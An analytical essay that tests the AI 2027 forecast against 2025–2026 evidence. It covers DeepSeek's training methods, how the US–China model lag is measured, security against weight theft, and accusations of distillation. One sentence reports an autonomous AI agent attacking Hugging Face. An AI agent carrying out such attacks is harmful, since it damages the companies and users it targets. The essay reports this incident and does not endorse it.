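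*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and had better chips. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, also 11 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses. V3's sparse activation can therefore account for nearly the whole difference in chip-hours.

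DeepSeek's other savings did more to help it get the most out of weak hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the first US export rules. A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers found that this communication took about as long as the computation. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers and rearranged the work so that chips could send data for one batch while processing another.

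They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Numbers that short are imprecise, and one unusually large value can make the rounding less accurate for all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scale, added up results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the network in longer formats. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit run.

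Compressed attention reduces the memory a model needs while running. A language model generates each new token using all the earlier ones, and it normally stores two long lists of numbers, the keys and values, for each of them. V3 stores one short list from which it can reconstruct both. This list has 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for the standard method with the same dimensions. The memory savings let a chip handle longer texts or more users at once, which became important when DeepSeek used the model to generate millions of long answers to train R1.

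### How R1 learned to reason

Developers had mostly taught models to reason by showing them solutions that people had written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned without such solutions. DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. It used tasks that a simple program could mark, such as math problems with one right answer and coding problems with test cases. The program gave points for a correct result and for setting out the reasoning in the required format, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

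The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so it learns only from questions it solves some of the time. The older standard method trains a second network to predict the score. DeepSeek avoided that extra training by using the group average instead.

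R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The answers also grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training.

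Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 20% more than V3's. A company that already had a good base model could therefore add reasoning with little extra compute once OpenAI had shown it was possible.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million figure is an estimate of the cost of renting chips for one training run. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed $2 an hour, and wrote in the same report that the total excluded earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, the later training of R1 and the cost of buying the chips.

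The AI Futures Project answered in *Why America Wins* that the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion. It gave no source, but the figure matches a January 2025 estimate of DeepSeek's total spending on servers by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. At roughly $35,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that sum would buy about 46,000 chips, more than 20 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The figure is plausible as the total for everything the company had bought, but not as the cost of V3 or R1, because the same machines also serve customers, run experiments and train later models. This difference in what is counted explains most of the nearly 300-fold gap between the two figures.

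The larger number still supports the authors' argument that DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before the export controls took full effect, not because it needed few. V3's final run occupied 2,048 chips for less than two months, but DeepSeek also needed chips to find out which designs worked. The computing power used to find a method is a better guide to what a country needs to lead than the final run, which better indicates what it needs to follow once someone has published the method.

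Timing also made R1 look closer to the frontier than it was. Outsiders in January 2025 were comparing it with OpenAI's released models, but OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out. It released o3 in April 2025. On Epoch AI's scale of general ability, o3 is about six months of progress ahead of R1.

The AI Futures Project added that Western models from the same period probably offered better performance for the price. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, agreed later in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. But in CAISI's April 2026 tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability.

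DeepSeek looked even better when training compute was taken into account. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about eight times as much compute as DeepSeek to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released a month after R1 and scored only slightly higher. Elon Musk's company xAI used about 100 times as much for Grok 3 as DeepSeek had for V3. Grok 3 scored 139 on Epoch AI's scale, and an updated V3 from March 2025 scored 137. These are estimates, and Grok 3 may simply have been an inefficient model. But a two-point lead from a hundredfold advantage in compute is hard to reconcile with the authors' view that "it all comes down to compute."

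They also expected successes like DeepSeek's to become harder with the controls in place, but so far that has not happened. During 2025 Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Moonshot all released strong models. Most of the leading Chinese models took between 3.6 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, hardly more than V3, yet the best Chinese score rose from 139 in January to 145 in July. Better methods must explain much of that gain, although American companies say Chinese developers also trained on the outputs of American models.

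### What DeepSeek says about its chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him and also argues that V3 shows the limits of export controls, since a country can still build models near the frontier through better algorithms. Both can be true, because the controls can slow a company down without stopping it.

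The company was more specific in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on the model it released that December. It claimed that V3.2 matched GPT-5, then four months old, on reasoning tests, but listed three weaknesses compared with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. V3.2 had a narrower knowledge of the world, which DeepSeek attributed to "fewer total training FLOPs" (less training compute). DeepSeek planned to address this by using more compute in the main stage of training. V3.2 also usually needed more tokens to match the quality of Gemini's answers, and it was worse at complex tasks.

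These admissions fit the way DeepSeek had economized. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves a model at mathematics and programming, but it does not teach the model facts it missed in the main stage of training. Needing more tokens per answer also shifts some of the computing from training to use, which puts a continuing demand on a country short of chips. DeepSeek would benefit if the controls were lifted, so Liang's complaint alone would be weak evidence. The weaknesses in V3.2 are easier to believe because a company gains little by advertising them.

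### How test scores become months

To express a lag in months, researchers first place many models on one scale of ability. CAISI and Epoch AI both borrow a method from school testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model gets more credit for solving hard tasks than easy ones, and two models can be compared even if they were not run on exactly the same tests. Epoch AI works with whole benchmarks and also estimates how sharply each one separates strong models from weak ones. On its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

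The second step is to find when American models reached the Chinese model's score. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. The margin of error for a single model is often three points either way, or more than two months.

This looks backward, but one can also forecast how long China will take to reach today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated both. The blogger also noted that capability rises in jumps as companies release models, so the answer depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just below it, the one just above it, or a smooth trend.

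Because of those jumps, the lag rises and falls within a year. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145, about the same as a Gemini model Google had released in March, so China was four months behind. DeepSeek's V3.2 also scored 145 when it came out in December, but by then the Gemini model was eight months old. The lag had doubled because no Chinese company had clearly beaten Qwen3 in the meantime, while American companies had kept improving.

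### The gap through 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In a later analysis, it found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese by then, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two estimates can differ because a sudden advance by an American company immediately widens the gap in points with the newest American model. The lag in months is counted from the first American model that was equally good, so it grows only as time passes.

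DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5 and therefore eight months behind the best American models. The two assessments differed mostly because they used different tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent, level with the best American model on one and three points behind it on the other two. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, the same three models scored 46, 63 and 79 percent, respectively.

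CAISI's overall scores imply that if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. It capped the tokens a model could use on long tasks, which may have lowered V4's scores if V4 used as many tokens as V3.2. Even so, developers cannot easily prepare a model for a test they have never seen, so CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

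The most impressive Chinese release of the year was Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building web pages and other things users see. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models in his newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine.

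How far K3 had caught up depends on the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, ranked it third in the world. Using that company's index, scaling01 calculated that K3 was about a month and a half behind and Chinese models in general about three months. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, and the trend lines were six months apart. Agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Chinese models are especially good, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI covers more ground, including research-level mathematics, where K3 still did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. But K3's ECI score could be too high, because scaling01 computed it partly from Moonshot's own results.

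The two indexes also lead to different projections. If the trends of July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI.

British and American government testers found a larger difference in cyberattack skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models 28.5. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start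 of 2025, according to The Decoder.

| Chinese model | Released | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | ECI | about 4 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | July 2025 | ECI | about 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | ECI | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | DeepSeek's own tests | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |
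| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The evidence from the autumn is thinner. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on September 10 and an update in October. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the model, though smaller than its flagship, beat K3 on several benchmarks and Anthropic's Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some. These results again come from DeepSeek's own tests, and CAISI's tests of V4 had found much weaker performance than DeepSeek claimed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

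Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be read as a trend. They also can't be converted into months without knowing how hard the last few points are to gain. V4 was only 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on two of the mathematics competitions, but 34 points behind on PortBench.

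### What the measurements miss

The indexes date an American ability from the day a company releases a model, but the company may have been using the model for months by then. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7 for a limited group of users, and the public got a model about as capable, Fable 5, only in June, three and a half months after employees got Mythos Preview. A spring 2026 forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, made the same point about Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Kimi had matched a two-month-old Anthropic model on the Artificial Analysis index, but the writer thought Mythos put the true gap at about six months, since Moonshot had probably released its model within weeks of finishing it.

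Unreleased models matter especially in a story like *AI 2027*, where the leading company uses its best AI to speed up its own research before selling it to anyone. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese companies would match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The trends of the two fastest Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu, pointed to late December 2026, nearly nine months after the announcement. scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and a successor to Fable 5 and were holding them back. Both companies have since moved on to newer models, so K3's position in July is a poor guide to how it compares in December.

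Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, of which 24 measured vision or work as an agent, and none measured hard mathematics, cybersecurity or the handling of very long texts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice. After correcting for that, he was unsure whether it was any better than expected for a Chinese model of its size, and he noted that its preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the Chinese trend. American companies tune their models too, so tuning affects the measured lag only to the extent that Chinese companies do more of it, as CAISI's results for V4 suggest DeepSeek did.

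The scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, or how fast. A model that needs twice as many tokens per answer, and whose owner has a fifth as many chips, is less useful than another with the same score. In an intelligence explosion, the number and speed of the copies would matter as much as the ability of each one. China is further behind in the number and speed of copies it can run than any of these lags suggest.

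### The forecast of six months

*AI 2027* put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026, which was a good forecast. Broad measures from April to July 2026 put the best released Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best released American ones, except for the Artificial Analysis index, which gave a much smaller gap. The scenario also counts OpenBrain's unreleased models, so a fair comparison should add some time to these estimates. If the delay in releasing Mythos was typical, K3's lag of around five months becomes eight or nine, and the scenario slightly overestimated China. If most American models reach the public within weeks, six months is about right.

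The authors' explanation of the lag has held up less well than their estimate of its size. They expected China to stay this close by pooling most of its chips, but by July 2026 Chinese companies had done so without pooling. Several of them, each with a small share of the country's compute, had taken turns in the lead: DeepSeek with R1, Alibaba with Qwen3, DeepSeek again with V4, then Moonshot with K3. That better fits the authors' other explanation, that ideas spread between companies and countries.

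## Stealing, copying and publishing as ways to catch up

In *AI 2027*, spies inside OpenBrain pass its methods to China for years, and then China steals a finished model in one operation. In the public record of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, Chinese developers have learned from American models mainly by collecting those models' answers, and companies in both countries have learned from each other's published work.

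### Why China waits to steal

In the story, China's intelligence agencies expect to get OpenBrain's weights perhaps once. When they should try depends on how useful the model would be and how likely the theft is to succeed. Agent-1 would speed up China's algorithmic research by nearly 50 percent, while Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace. Agent-2 thus adds about four times as much speed, so waiting for it makes sense unless better security cuts the chance of success by more than three quarters.

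By waiting, China also goes about seven months without Agent-1, which would have given it three or four months' worth of extra research in that time. A stolen Agent-2 could make up for that in two or three months. Chinese leaders could not know these numbers in advance, but their spies at OpenBrain know what Agent-2 can do. The leaders order the theft just as the US government is adding security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract, and the new measures come too late to prevent it.

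### How secure the companies are

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted how quickly OpenBrain could protect its models. He used a RAND scale that ranks defenses by the strongest attacker they should stop. In Dean's version, a company reaches a level when it has a 95 percent chance of defeating the corresponding kind of attacker over two months.

| Level | Attacker the company can stop | Attacker's budget | When the leading US company's weights are this secure |
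|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | before 2025 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort | up to $10,000 | before 2025 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and disloyal employees | up to $1 million | 2026 |
| 4 | Routine operations by foreign intelligence agencies | up to $10 million | 2027, after the theft |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | around the end of 2027 |

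OpenBrain therefore has only level 3 security when one of the world's most capable states makes stealing its model a priority. Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024 because he assumed about a thousand employees at these companies could work with the weights. He thought Google might be at level 3. He expected little improvement in 2025, because broad access helped researchers work quickly and companies had less reason to protect their models when DeepSeek was giving away one nearly as good.

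Dean argued that research methods are much harder to protect than weights. He compared a 2-terabyte model with about a kilobyte of text, which could hold a valuable part of a month's discoveries and which an employee could remember. He called this a millionfold difference, but his figures make it about two-billionfold. He expected around 2,000 people at the leading company to know these secrets in 2026, and about 1 percent of those people, or 20, to be passing them to China willingly or under pressure. He started from a rate of 0.5 percent in 2024, roughly the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. Once AI does most of the research, OpenBrain can limit the secrets to about 200 people, but it cannot protect them at level 5 until 2028.

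Dean based part of the forecast on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Most of them expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. They also thought companies would probably need government help to reach level 5, and that doing so would take more than six months even as a top national priority. They found it plausible that a group of 200 closely watched employees would include a spy. People who attend such workshops may worry about these attacks more than other specialists do. A theft before 2030 is also much more likely than one in February 2027.

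The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting in Washington of about fifty experts from government, industry and universities. Participants thought many leading laboratories were still secured more like universities or startups than like organizations guarding national secrets.

### What China gets from the theft

The theft reduces China's lag from about six months to two, but China then progresses at only half of OpenBrain's pace, because running and improving a stolen model takes chips and DeepCent has half as many. The stolen model also starts to go out of date immediately, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and soon replaces it, while DeepCent has to make its own improvements.

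China can be only two months behind while moving at half OpenBrain's speed because OpenBrain is accelerating. Its progress multiplier rises from 3 in January to 25 in August, so most of its progress comes late. If China had drawn level in February and both sides had then worked at constant speeds, China would have been three months behind by August. If we instead estimate the multiplier for the months between the scenario's figures, OpenBrain would have passed China's August position less than two months earlier, so the lag in months stays short even as the technical gap grows.

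### Why the story has only one theft

Some readers doubted that China would steal a model only once. One argued online that an attacker with so much money and so many insiders should manage more than one theft, and that China could also copy a model by training on its answers. A contributor to the scenario replied that a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible and that the decision had been close. The team settled on one theft partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second one slower and more difficult. China was also only two or three months behind, so a newer model seemed to offer too little to justify another attempt.

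Another commenter, who had read the scenario before publication, pointed out that Agent-3 is a very large file. By limiting how much data can leave its data centers, OpenBrain could stretch a theft over months and give American intelligence time to notice. The commenter had since become less confident in this argument because developers were getting more of their gains from extra training of smaller models, which are harder to guard this way. The commenter now guessed that China would steal the results of that extra training again, and probably the full weights too.

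A second theft, this time of Agent-4, might bring China almost level with OpenBrain for a few weeks and make OpenBrain's leaders feel even less able to pause. China would still progress more slowly because DeepCent would have half as many chips. The half-speed pace is therefore a firmer part of the forecast than the two-month gap.

### Thefts on the public record

No theft of a leading American model's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed by December 2026. This is consistent with *AI 2027*, in which China first steals weights in February 2027. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that the companies' defenses work, because victims may not notice an intrusion for a long time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussion warned that laboratories had limited visibility into their own systems and might learn of a break-in only afterwards or from someone else.

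In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The charges fit Dean's expectation that methods would leak more easily than weights, though one case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

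### Learning from American models' answers

Most American accusations now concern distillation. American companies have spent heavily to protect their models' weights from hackers and disloyal staff, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that these defenses don't stop distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In late 2024, they selected about 5,000 answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and put together 10,750 training examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of compute because they can pay for a difficult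 answer once and reuse it.

Distillation is a standard technique, and American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems. Anthropic also restricts access from certain regions, including China.

American complaints predate R1. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had used large-scale distillation to steal its intellectual property. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts* adds that on the same day Google reported campaigns that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its Gemini models'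 reasoning. Google did not name the companies it suspected.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for about 150,000.

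The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, described the campaigns in a memo as deliberate and "industrial-scale". On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the three companies Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 left out the cost of data obtained this way.

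The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web noted that this is different from saying that Beijing directed them. The documents that Reuters reviewed similarly show Chinese officials encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instructions for companies to copy American models.

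A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the September accusations as an attack on China's development in AI. Chinese officials had been somewhat more open in private. When American officials raised the subject at a July meeting in Chengdu, the Chinese side defended distillation as normal practice and said it was willing to act against actual theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

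### How much distillation explains

The companies' records are good evidence that somebody collected many answers, but much weaker evidence of how far those answers improved Chinese models. The companies also compete with the ones they accuse. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

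In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert tried to estimate the effect of distillation from Anthropic's numbers. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Lambert thought this was enough to make a meaningful difference, since his team had used 20 billion for the corresponding stage of training its Olmo 3 model. But he doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies' success, and he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

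He may have dismissed DeepSeek's share too quickly. Using his estimate of the length of an exchange, that share is between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1's reasoning into another model. But DeepSeek probably gained less than that comparison suggests, because it divided its questions among several purposes, including grading answers and finding ways to respond to politically sensitive questions.

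Lambert's main argument is that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace them. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute. Distillation can give a model a good start on a new kind of problem, but the developer still has to do the compute-intensive training afterwards. As this training becomes more important, copied answers contribute less to the final result.

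Lambert later added in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers have had trouble using answers from the newest models, and sometimes get better results from a smaller one. He also thought Moonshot had finished Kimi K3 too soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 to have distilled much from it. Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models, but K3's lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding probably did not come from copying Fable 5.

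Beren (2026) agrees that distillation helps a model begin to reason, but argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese companies much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most. Large technology companies have more data of their own, such as ByteDance's videos.

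Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts more weight on copying. It credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent but says they stay close to American ones through distillation and chips obtained through smuggling and overseas data centers. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own sources of training data. This supports the claim that distillation saves effort, but it doesn't show how far behind the companies would be without it.

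According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Epoch AI's analyst guessed that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, but probably not close it. The evidence for this estimate is thin, because the savings vary greatly between tests. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent.

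Suppose distillation cuts the compute a developer needs to a third. If the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as the scenario's compute forecast projected, a developer with a tenth of that compute is about 23 months behind, and distillation removes 11 of those months. The remaining lag of about a year is still longer than the four to eight months that most tests showed in 2026. Either distillation saves more than this, or Chinese companies have other ways of making up the difference. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because Chinese companies have a record of inventing methods that need less compute.

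Distillation also works only while American companies let outsiders use their models. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so China cannot collect its answers and has to steal the weights. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 was a small step in that direction. Toner (2026) told the Senate that companies must balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. This gives them a reason not to limit access much further. If they began keeping their best models private for long periods, distillation would become less useful and theft more tempting.

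### Papers, open models and people who change jobs

Developers can also learn a lot from knowing that something is possible, as the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 showed. Epoch AI gives an earlier example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Even if a company fully understood how the leader had built a new model on the day it came out, it might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working during that time. Stealing the weights avoids this delay, which is the main reason a single theft can do more for China in the story than years of leaked secrets.

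Chinese companies publish much of their work, so American companies learn from them too. DeepSeek described in detail its compressed attention and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, and anyone can study or use them. Dean expected this openness to continue as long as China was behind, because Chinese developers would gain more from sharing with one another than they would lose by helping the Americans. In the story, China becomes secretive only after it steals Agent-2 and has more to protect.

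Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained the base version of its Inkling model independently but used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training. Moonshot's open release let Thinking Machines do this legally, but the company would have needed permission to use GPT or Claude in the same way.

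Chinese models can also be useful for security work. When an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, its security team first tried a leading American model, but the model's safeguards hindered the work. The team then used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to detect the attack and understand its extent, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

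This exchange may shrink. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private, and Epoch AI had seen signs of the same change at Alibaba. But companies have changed direction before. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1, and Meta moved away from the open releases it had once championed.

Researchers who change jobs carry ideas both ways between the United States and China, but American companies can pay them more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably helps the United States more than China, although a few people returning with the right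 knowledge could still be very valuable to a Chinese company.

### Chinese invention and suspicion of Chinese researchers

*AI 2027* is right that Chinese companies have often followed American ones, but it gives too little weight to what they added. The scenario credits DeepCent with impressive work on limited compute, yet from February 2027 the company's progress depends on a stolen American model, which can leave the impression that Chinese engineers invent little. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google produced many of the field's most notable advances, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, but the real DeepSeek also invented cheaper methods of its own. Such work helps explain how Chinese companies stayed close without any publicly known theft of model weights.

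The plot could also make people suspicious of Chinese-born researchers in the United States. *AI 2027* describes "legions of CCP spies" at OpenBrain, and when the government demands security clearances, the company sidelines or fires some of its foreign employees. But the spy who remains after the clearances is not Chinese, a detail that works against judging people by nationality.

A defender of the plot can reply that Chinese state espionage is well documented. In August 2026, the American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) carried a government warning about QTFY, a China-linked hacking group targeting military organizations and critical infrastructure. A government with such hackers would probably use them against AI companies if it thought the companies' models were important enough.

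Evidence about state hackers does not justify suspecting employees because of where they were born. Spy agencies can bribe or threaten people of any nationality, and even at the peak of Dean's forecast, 99 percent of the people with access to OpenBrain's secrets are not passing them on. Broad suspicion would also weaken America's advantage in recruiting worldwide. If Chinese researchers left because they felt unwelcome, Chinese companies could hire them and gain their experience.

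## Whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI

In *AI 2027*, hawks in the Chinese Communist Party persuade the General Secretary in mid-2026 to join the AI race, despite his distrust of software companies. His decision leads to China's national AI project and its theft of American model weights.

In the forecast, China does not start racing until mid-2026. Most of the specialists who dispute the idea of an AGI race wrote in 2025 or early 2026, before that change, and their accounts largely match the forecast for that period. They were also answering American politicians and technology executives, not Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Their evidence is still useful because it suggests how much Chinese leaders' position would have had to change by now to match the forecast.

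### The case that Beijing wants useful AI rather than AGI

In early 2025 ChinaTalk presented the arguments as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. The Believer points to a five-year Bank of China program worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). The Skeptic replies that the money is for the whole industry, including robots and new materials, and that state banks avoid risky research. The Believer notes that the Politburo, a council of the Party's top leaders, stressed general AI in spring 2023. The Skeptic answers that when the industry ministry later funded "AGI" projects, the target was data centers with just 1,024 chips, and that the ministry lumped AGI together with the metaverse.

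ChinaTalk thought the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. The Skeptic noted that when General Secretary Xi Jinping met technology executives after DeepSeek's success, the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. This detail fits the scenario's portrayal of the General Secretary well.

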